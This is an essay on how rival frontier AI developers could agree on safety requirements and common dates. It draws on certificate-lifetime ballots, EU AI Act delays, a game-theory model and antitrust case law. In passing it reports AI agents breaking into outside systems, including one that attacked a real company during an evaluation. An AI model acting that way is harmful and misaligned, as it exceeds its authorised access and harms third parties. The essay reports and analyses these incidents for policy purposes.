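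### Apple's own limit in 2020

At a meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, Apple's representative told the other members that Apple would impose the 398-day limit through its own list of trusted authorities, without waiting for a third ballot. The limit would apply only to certificates issued on or after 1 September 2020. Google supported the move at the same meeting, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020).

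The requirement was clear, but the consequences of breaking it were not. Asked whether Apple's software would block sites with longer certificates, Apple's representative Clint Wilson said he believed so but needed to check. Two weeks later, Wilson (2020) announced the limit on a public mailing list in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*. A representative of the authority GlobalSign replied that Apple's email, support article and written policy did not match, and he could not tell whether an overlong certificate would simply fail to work or would count as a breach by the authority. Another participant complained that Apple had told the industry in person first, which left the press to report hearsay.

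Even a member who handled public enquiries for the CA/Browser Forum was confused. In *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, he described drafting a reply that said Apple would not penalise certificate authorities. Colleagues corrected him, saying that Apple could impose penalties up to removal from its list. An organisation that holds a formal vote must first settle such details in a text everyone can read. Apple moved faster partly because it skipped this step.

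The other browser makers followed Apple, some more willingly than others. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wrote on the mailing list that she would have preferred agreement in the CA/Browser Forum, but that the change was already under way. Google announced in *Certificate Lifetimes* that Chrome would reject longer certificates from the same date and might stop trusting an authority that issued them. Mozilla surveyed the authorities on its list and found that all intended to comply by 1 September.

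After this, in July 2020, the CA/Browser Forum voted on a package that copied the browser makers' separate rules, including the limit, into the common requirements. According to *Ballot SC031* (2020), it passed by 15 votes to four among certificate authorities and by five to none among certificate consumers, with one abstention in each group. Seven of the authorities that voted yes had voted no ten months earlier: Certum, GDCA, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, SwissSign, TWCA and TrustCor. All four that voted no had also voted no in 2019.

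The seven authorities' yes votes do not show that they had changed their minds about certificate lifetimes. The package contained other rules, and rejecting it would not have brought back 825-day certificates, because Apple had already decided to refuse them and Google was going to do the same. Approving the package confirmed Apple's decision, but it at least gave the authorities one text to follow and auditors one text to check.

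### Detection and penalties

A certificate's start and end dates are written inside it, and authorities record new certificates in public logs, so anyone can find one that lasts too long without inspecting an authority's offices or relying on its honesty. After the limit took effect, Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy*, on Mozilla's public bug tracker, that GoDaddy had issued a number of certificates that exceeded it. GoDaddy was one of the authorities that had switched its vote from no to yes, so the breach was more likely a mistake than a protest.

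Browser makers sometimes use their strongest penalty. On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) attributes the decision to a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates issued up to 31 July 2025 would continue to work, which gave website owners time to find another supplier. Google made the decision alone, without a vote of the CA/Browser Forum. An authority that loses Chrome's trust can still issue certificates, but few websites will want them because Chrome users would see a full-page warning.

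### The staged dates of 2025

By 2025 the limit had been 398 days for over four years. Clint Wilson of Apple then proposed a much lower one, endorsed by Google, Mozilla and Sectigo, a large certificate authority. The members discussed the proposal from late January until April. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reports that 25 authorities voted for it, none voted against it and five abstained, while all four participating browser makers voted for it. Zacharopoulos's *Results of Review Period* (2025) announced that the ballot took effect on 16 May.

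The maximum lifetime of a web certificate falls to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). By the last date, once an authority has checked that a customer controls a web address, it may reuse that check for only ten days. Wilson's proposal said the schedule should give early notice and leave room for changes if problems appeared, because it was impossible to foresee all the effects.

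| Ballot | Maximum lifetime | Authorities (yes–no–abstain) | Certificate consumers (yes–no–abstain) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185, February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24–3 | 2–2–1 | Failed |
| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20–2 | 7–0–0 | Failed |
| SC31, July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15–4–1 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| SC081v3, April 2025 | 200, then 100, then 47 days | 25–0–5 | 4–0–0 | Passed |

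A 47-day limit attracted no opposition, even though a 398-day limit had failed twice. The authorities may have learned from 2020 that browser makers can impose a limit anyway, so an authority gains little by voting no and may get a better schedule by joining the discussion. Short lifetimes may also have become less of a burden as automation spread. The long schedule must also have helped, since customers without automation had almost four years to install it before the 47-day limit. We can't tell from the votes alone how much each of these mattered, but I find it hard to believe that the authorities would have agreed unanimously if Apple had backed down in 2020.

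### The EU AI Act

Of the three systems, only the AI Act had its dates set by people who had no part in writing the detailed requirements. EU legislators fixed the dates in the law. Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were to begin on 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into products that already had their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, were to begin on 2 August 2027.

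The law requires companies to manage risks, keep records and make their systems suitably accurate, among other things, but it leaves open what counts as enough. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. The resulting standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted one and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without the standards, a company has to work out for itself what "suitably accurate" means, and the national authority may disagree.

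The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to apply them. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The new target was about a year and a half after the original deadline, and after the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

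The drafters were not entirely to blame. The EU did not publish the final law until July 2024, so they had less than ten months with the definitive text. They also had to get experts from many countries to agree on a subject with few established methods. The legislators had set a date that depended on committees they did not control, and the committees faced no penalty for finishing late. The law allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards did not arrive, but that would also have taken time.

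In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the dates as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on final dates if that took too long. This would have given companies a known period to prepare, but it would also have given anyone who wanted a delay a reason to slow down the drafting of standards. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. They delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the law, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

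The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the original deadline, and companies preparing to meet it had already paid for most of the work. Companies that had bet on a delay had saved that money, so more may do the same the next time the EU sets a date before the details are ready.

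Whether the delay was necessary depends on how much companies needed the standards. The duties were in the law, and a careful company could have met them without a standard, as companies do with many other laws. But a small firm might have spent a lot on lawyers and still misjudged what the law required. The EU could have kept the August date and told authorities to be lenient at first with companies that had made a serious attempt to comply. This would have rewarded early preparation but left companies dependent on the goodwill of 27 national governments.

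The delay concerned high-risk uses, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those of the frontier developers. But the White House accord follows much the same order, with roadmaps due before the standards they are supposed to meet. The accord's dates are also easier to change, because a developer can revise its roadmap by publishing a new one, while the EU had to pass a law to move its deadlines.

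### Control over access to the market

Apple lost the vote in 2019 but got its way in 2020 because certificate authorities need access to Apple's users. A website is unlikely to buy a certificate that fails on every iPhone. Certificate authorities therefore have to satisfy all the main browser makers, which usually means following the strictest. If one browser maker sets an early deadline, that can become the deadline for the whole industry. Visa and Mastercard have similar power over shops, few of which could afford to stop accepting either card.

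No frontier developer has this kind of control over its rivals. If Anthropic announced that from March it would monitor every agent it tests, the early date would bind only Anthropic. OpenAI's customers could keep using OpenAI's models whether or not OpenAI introduced the same monitoring.

Some of the developers' suppliers come closer to being able to enforce a standard. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to developers they also compete with. A cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that had not passed an audit, but it would lose a very large customer, which might well move to another supplier. Apple faced no comparable loss when it rejected certificates that were valid for too long. Governments have stronger powers, as the American directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

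Browser makers also found it easier to demand early dates because they only had to change some software, while certificate authorities and website owners did most of the work by replacing certificates more often. A developer that proposes a common date for AI safety controls will have to meet it too, which is a reason to expect developers to propose later, though perhaps more realistic, dates than browser makers did.

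Even a company that can shut others out needs a rule it can apply. Apple's software can instantly check whether a certificate's lifetime exceeds 398 days, but a cloud company could not apply the accord's call for "robust" controls in the same way, because the accord doesn't define the term.

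## Whether rivals agree more easily on requirements than on dates

One might expect rivals to agree fairly easily on what a standard should require, but not on when each must meet it, since a developer has to meet any common date it proposes.

Rivals may agree more easily on requirements than on dates because drafting a requirement can cost far less than meeting it by a given date. Drafting takes engineers, lawyers and many meetings, but the companies share the expense. The cost of meeting a date comes mainly from losing customers to rivals that release products without waiting to comply. A company that stays out of the drafting also risks having to follow rules its competitors wrote. Each company therefore has as much reason to help write the rules as to avoid being the first one bound by them.

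Some of what developers did in autumn 2026 is consistent with the idea that rivals agree more easily on requirements than on dates. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the three companies are planning a body to set practical benchmarks for safety commitments they have already made. The article gives a rough date for launching the body but none for meeting its benchmarks. In his September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to his company without waiting for anyone else. But he left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies, some forms of which he called "legally challenging", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Giving evaluators access delays a developer's work far less than limiting the pace of progress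 does.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to adopt a requirement or hold out. The invented numbers below combine profit and whatever a company gains from a safer market, with A's result first in each pair.

| | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | −7, 8 |
| A holds out | 8, −7 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 8 by holding out and only 4 by adopting. If B holds out, A gets 0 by holding out and loses 7 by adopting. Holding out is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both hold out and get 0, although each would get 4 if both adopted.

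Dates matter because a company that moves early adopts the standard alone for a while. If A starts in March and B in September, A spends six months in the worst position in the table while B is in the best. The table leaves out the work of drafting, since the two companies can spend a year writing a text together and then both decline to adopt it.

Suppose that any company that does not adopt faces an expected penalty, p, equal to its chance of being caught multiplied by what it would then have to pay. A fine of 20 with a one-in-four chance of detection makes p equal to 5. Lawsuits and lost contracts can also count towards p. A company that holds out now gets 8 − p if its rival adopts and −p if its rival holds out too.

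| Expected penalty | Best choice if the rival adopts | Best choice if the rival holds out | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Hold out | Hold out | Neither adopts |
| Between 4 and 7 | Adopt | Hold out | Both adopt, or neither does |
| Above 7 | Adopt | Adopt | Both adopt |

The lower threshold is what a company gains by taking advantage of a cautious rival (8 − 4), and the upper one is what it loses by being cautious alone. A penalty between the two, such as 5, could sustain an existing agreement but be too small to start one. Nobody knows the real values for AI developers.

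### Common dates and conditional commitments

In the middle range, each company wants to do whatever the other does. If A thinks B will adopt with probability q, adopting is worth 4q − 7(1 − q) to A and holding out is worth 8q − p, where p is the penalty. Adopting is better when q is above (7 − p)/3. That threshold is two-thirds with a penalty of 5 and one-third with a penalty of 6.

A common date can raise A's estimate of q. If both companies have announced 1 March, each can watch the other hire staff and prepare, and neither expects to be the only adopter for months. But when the penalty is below 4, a common date doesn't help, because A would rather hold out even if it were certain that B would adopt on time.

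Each company could also promise to adopt if the others do. A company that signs this promise never has to adopt alone, so it avoids the loss of 7. In the middle range, signing cannot leave it worse off than refusing. If B refuses, A incurs the same penalty as if it had refused too. If B adopts or signs the same clause, A gets 4, which is more than it could get by refusing.

The clause can work without a penalty if both companies sign it and it is binding. A company that backs out also releases its rival, so it gets 0 instead of 8. This assumes that each company can quickly see whether the other has adopted the standard. A company that can fake adoption for a year still gets most of the benefit of holding out.

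Two such clauses can also produce a deadlock in which each company waits for the other to go first. The obvious remedy is to combine the clause with a date, for instance by promising to adopt on 1 March if the others have signed by 1 February. (Whether competition law allows rivals to exchange such promises is a separate problem.)

If a clause binds six companies only when all of them join, one refusal releases the other five. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, likewise argues that coordinated efforts are doomed if one party does not comply, and points to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as the likely holdout. Forlini's claim is too strong as a general rule, because a clause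 could take effect when four of the six sign. It might last if the other two could not take too many customers from those four.

The game also has only one round, whereas developers release new models every few months. If a company holds out once and its rival responds by holding out in every later round, the company gains an extra 4 once and then loses 4 in every later round. Even without a penalty, it will prefer to keep adopting as long as each round matters to it at least half as much as the round before. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race may not care that much about later rounds.

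### Disputes over requirements

The weakest premise in the argument is that requirements are easy to agree on, because the text may favour one company's methods. OpenAI, for example, monitors its agents partly with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If a standard required this method, OpenAI would already have most of what it needed, while a rival that only checked logs of its agents' actions would have to build a new system and pay to run it. OpenAI has also proposed a common measure of capability, and its own published scores on that measure come from its internal code.

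The long dispute between certificate authorities and browser makers was also mainly about a requirement, the 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes, and moving the start date by a month was not enough to get the limit approved.

Better evidence comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) collected 3,521 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. During those years the internet turned from a mostly academic network into a business, and the share of IETF participants from private organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Simcoe used a "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of .com and .net email domains on a working group's mailing list, as a rough measure of how much money was at stake in that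 group.

Commercial groups might also be slow because they work on harder technical problems. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe compared standards, which the IETF formally endorses, with informational and experimental documents, which IETF groups publish through the same procedure but nobody has to follow. A difficult problem or a slow chair should delay both kinds, while companies have little reason to fight over a document without an endorsement. Simcoe measured how the delay for each kind changed as groups became more commercial, and attributed the difference to conflict over who would benefit.

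Standards took 774 days on average, and unendorsed documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard's time, relative to an unendorsed document. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days when he accounted for authors moving controversial proposals out of the standards process, but that figure is less precise. The effect was larger for applications, where companies were inventing new products, than for the older underlying technology. These estimates are from a draft of the paper that Simcoe published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012.

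Companies fight over requirements when money depends on them, sometimes for months. But the IETF writes compatibility standards, which companies tend to follow without a deadline or a fine, so the choice of text largely determines which company wins. Companies are less inclined to follow safety rules unprompted, so AI developers have less reason to fight over the wording. Simcoe did not study adoption dates, so we can't tell from his results whether dates would have been harder to settle.

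His comparison suggests that the Frontier Model Forum's 18 briefs are weak evidence that rivals could agree on a binding rule, because the briefs resemble the IETF's unendorsed documents.

In Simcoe's theoretical model, conflict causes excessive delay only when the winners cannot easily compensate the losers. AI developers could compensate each other to some extent by accepting two monitoring methods instead of one, or by sharing software, though a standard that accepts everybody's method may be too loose. When companies cannot compromise, talks can become a contest to see who can wait longest. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* shows in another model that letting a neutral party break the deadlock can improve the result, even if that party doesn't know which proposal is best.

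Dates are not always hard to agree on. The White House accord's six signatories accepted four dates in December, before they had a common requirement, but none of those dates holds back a model. How hard it is to agree seems to depend less on whether companies are negotiating a requirement or a date than on whether the two together would delay a product or force a company to change its methods.

### Pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI

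AI developers' record in 2026 is more mixed than in the game, where no developer would slow down alone unless it faced a large enough penalty.

In February, Anthropic moved in the direction the game predicts. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for a month and still be ahead. The change is good evidence that competition affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it does not show whether the company would have kept the pledge if its rivals had made the same one.

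Anthropic's new condition also differs from a promise to adopt a standard when rivals do, because it depends on how advanced the rivals are rather than on what they do. If two developers are equally advanced and each will pause only when ahead, neither pauses, even if both would gladly pause together.

OpenAI slowed down twice after its agents attacked or entered outside systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said meeting its stricter security standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, as Help Net Security reported. Greg Brockman, its president, later said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

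OpenAI's pause in September covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards. The Greek site Infocom reports that OpenAI also said there that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI's position resembles the middle range of the game, where a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

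OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution, even without a common rule. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into other people's systems, and a repeat would expose it to lawsuits, investigations and perhaps a government order, so its expected penalty had probably risen a good deal. The reports include no estimate of the competitive disadvantage, and a company asking for rules that would also bind its rivals has a reason to emphasise it.

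OpenAI was also short of computing power. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, and that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of heavy use of its Astra model. A company gives up less by pausing training if it can use the chips to serve customers, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

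In August, OpenAI would not say when its slowdown in AI development had started or when work would return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. It may not have known when its safeguards would be ready, but its rivals could not plan around an unannounced end date.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by a sudden rise in the penalty. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company moved dozens of engineers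 from capabilities work to security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some of the lost time.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original start date or the new one. Its author still thinks there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is less certain how much the delay cost Anthropic, which released two new models on 9 November and so had something new to sell while the training run was on hold.

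In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". His main example is larger than the six-week delay. He said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. If that is accurate, a developer can accept a substantial commercial loss alone, at least when it starts out ahead.

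Anthropic's other proposals fit the argument about dates better. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one, but wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment, so he may have reasons for the difference other than competition. Still, the game predicts much the same behavior, with a company accepting a short wait on its own and seeking a longer one that binds its rivals too.

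### Zuckerberg's objection to coordination

Zuckerberg rejects the idea that developers need to slow down together. In a 15 September post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. He argued that users will avoid agents that do not follow their instructions and that companies are liable when their systems cause harm. As proof, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked other labs to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

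In the game's terms, Zuckerberg disputes the payoffs. If customers valued caution so much that a company adopting alone gained 1 instead of losing 7, it would adopt even if its rival refused. The rival would still hold out, because it would gain 8 by doing so and only 4 by adopting, unless liability or some other penalty reduced its payoff by more than 4. Zuckerberg's argument therefore requires both incentives to be strong. If they are, developers need neither a conditional commitment nor a common date.

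Commercial incentives for safety are probably strong for some risks. Meta's Muse agent can send emails and make purchases, and few people would use it again if it spent their money by mistake. A delay that makes such a product more secure may well pay for itself, so the Muse delay is poor evidence about controls that mainly protect other people. Customers don't see what a model does during internal testing, and they may not care much if it enters a stranger's network. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* notes that Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an evaluation in early August.

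Liability covers some of these cases, but a victim has to trace the damage to a particular developer and prove the case. Liability also works badly when a disaster is too large for the company to pay for. Amodei supports keeping liability but thinks it is not enough without regulation.

Zuckerberg also cares about time to market. In an essay in August, he warned that any policy that slowed American releases by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead, Punto Informatico reports. This is consistent with his account of Muse, since a company can choose when to delay one product, while a policy might delay all of them. But the warning suggests he would resist a common date that required Meta to hold back a model. The dates Meta accepted in December under the White House accord do not require it to do so.

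## What competition law lets developers agree on

When two developers each promise to adopt a safety rule if the other does, they have made an agreement between competitors. In the United States, the main law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

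Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without considering its possible benefits. The usual examples are agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits. Plaintiffs often lose at the first step, so the choice of test may decide the case. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

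Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover a company that acts alone. A developer can delay a model for a year, even if it expects its rivals to do the same, as long as the companies have not agreed to delay.

### Minimum requirements and agreed delays

Suppose six developers agree that none of them will release a model until an outside expert has tested its shutdown mechanism. A developer that passes in February can release in February. The six still compete to pass sooner and to build better mechanisms than the test requires, and customers learn something useful about what they are buying. Suppose instead that the six agree not to release a model before June. A developer that is ready in February has to wait, its customers go four months without a better product, and it gains nothing by finishing its safety work early.

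An agreement to require a safety test before release sets a condition on quality, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason. An agreement to ban releases until June looks much more like a cut in output. The two can overlap, because a test that nobody can pass until June has the same effect as the ban.

Developers can't defend the second agreement just by showing that it makes the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price for a project, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because, under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same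 argument. They might do better to argue that a pause improves the product, or that one disaster would destroy customers' trust in all of them, but no court has ruled on either argument for AI.

### Two Supreme Court cases on standard setting

The rule of reason protects a standard only if the people who write it don't use it against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the competitor was Hydrolevel, a small company that made a device to cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. Its version included a time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller.

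A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met its safety code. The chairman then wrote the answer without consulting the full subcommittee, and the society sent it on its letterhead. The reply implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

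The Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. Its officials had appeared to speak for it, and the majority thought liability would give the society a reason to police them.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on whether an electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed permitting it, and an expert panel agreed. Makers of steel conduit then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 annual meeting, and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and expenses. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal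 failed by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest of them, argued that it was in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and antitrust law generally does not punish companies for asking a government to act. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Allied Tube had helped make the decision inside a private body whose members had financial interests in it. The Court let stand a finding that Allied Tube was liable for the sales Indian Head lost because the code excluded its product.

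Together, the cases suggest some rules for an AI standards body. Employees should not draft interpretations of a standard that would benefit their own company, the full committee should review important interpretations, and anyone whose product fails should be able to see the reasons and appeal. The body should also limit how many votes one side can bring. Suppose a panel at the Frontier Model Forum had to decide whether checking logs counts as adequate monitoring of AI agents. If OpenAI, which already pays for a more expensive method, chaired the panel and wrote the answer alone, the facts would be uncomfortably close to those in *Hydrolevel*.

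### The 2004 Act and a member-run body

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies limited protection. It requires courts to judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, within 90 days of starting work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times that amount. The Act does not legalize conduct that fails the rule of reason.

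To qualify, a body must write voluntary consensus standards through an open procedure with a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. Congress expressly excluded the companies that take part from this protection, so a developer that misuses the process still risks triple damages. The Act also doesn't cover rivals who divide markets, fix prices or exchange sales and cost data that the standard doesn't need.

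Member-run AI bodies, as they usually operate, would probably not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, would have trouble showing a balance of interests. It might qualify if it opened its committees to customers, smaller developers and independent experts, and if no group could outvote the rest. A consortium that only wants to develop tests could more easily use an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which offers similar benefits to joint research ventures and also covers the participating companies.

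The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would be modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an organisation funded mostly by industry should test the most powerful systems before release. But securities industry bodies get their antitrust immunity from federal law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), for example, the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise those rates. An AI body modelled on FINRA would not get the same immunity without a similar statute.

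### European rules and the carmakers' case

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms.

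The third condition is a problem for AI safety standards, which are usually meant to be binding. A binding standard isn't automatically illegal, but the Commission would have to look at its actual effects. A separate chapter on sustainability standards is more permissive. It lets participants bind themselves to a minimum, provided they remain free to exceed it and the standard meets several other conditions. The chapter's examples of sustainability include human rights and animal welfare as well as pollution, but its application to AI safety is untested.

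In July 2021, the Commission decided a case that centred on carmakers' freedom to make cleaner cars. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove much of this pollution by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about the system. The Commission found that they had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and had exchanged sensitive information about their plans. This assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided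 a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The companies had competed on cleaner exhausts and then agreed to stop. The Commission treated that as a cartel in itself, which made it illegal whether or not any of them had broken emissions law, and the Commission did not have to measure what it cost buyers. It told the companies that it had no competition concerns about their agreement on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks or their discussions of quality standards for the fluid.

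AI developers could wrongly restrict competition through what they call a safety standard. If six companies agree to review at least 5% of the cases in which an agent tries to leave its test environment, any company can still review every case. If they privately agree that 5% is enough and that nobody will advertise more, they have stopped competing on safety. A lawful minimum can also become an unofficial maximum, which is one reason to publish how far each company exceeds it.

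### Four acts and their legal risk

The risk rises as developers move from describing how to measure safety towards deciding together when products will appear.

| Act | Likely test in the United States | How settled the law is | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test method | Rule of reason | Largely settled | A method designed to fail a rival's product |
| Agreeing a minimum requirement | Rule of reason | Settled in principle; results depend on procedure and effects | Biased drafting, or a ban on exceeding the minimum |
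| Exchanging planned adoption dates | Rule of reason, unless the exchange supports an agreed delay | Untested for AI safety | Private exchanges, especially of launch dates |
| Agreeing to pause training | Disputed: per se or rule of reason | Untested | A pause that also binds companies whose models are safe |

Publishing a test method doesn't restrain developers, since they can use other tests too. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information about vulnerabilities also carries fairly low antitrust risk. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, that statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It did not cover release timing or the pace of development.

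It is harder to say how competition law applies to a new kind of joint testing. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses without keeping each other's data. Because these models are already on sale, neither company would learn much about the other's plans. Musk has proposed that labs test each other's models before release. This could catch more problems in time, but it would also show each company what its rivals are about to sell and roughly when. An independent tester could do the same work without passing that information to rivals.

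A minimum requirement becomes legally riskier if the companies agree to punish outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners complained that gas companies refused to supply fuel for its burners because they lacked an industry association's seal of approval. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed and treated the alleged boycott as the kind of agreement that is illegal per se. Later courts have been less strict about boycotts, but cloud companies that jointly refused to serve any developer without a safety certificate would still be taking a real legal risk. A cloud company that refused on its own would face much less risk.

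The nearest American precedent on adoption dates also involves cars and pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 to hold back a device outside California until the 1963 models, and in 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether agreeing on a common date for safety equipment is illegal.

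The alleged agreement kept equipment off cars until every company was ready to install it. A common deadline of 31 January that lets any company act earlier is much easier to defend. Public roadmaps are also easier to defend, because customers and regulators can read them too. If the six signatories of the White House accord privately shared drafts containing launch dates for their next models, they would be exchanging the sort of information that helps a cartel work.

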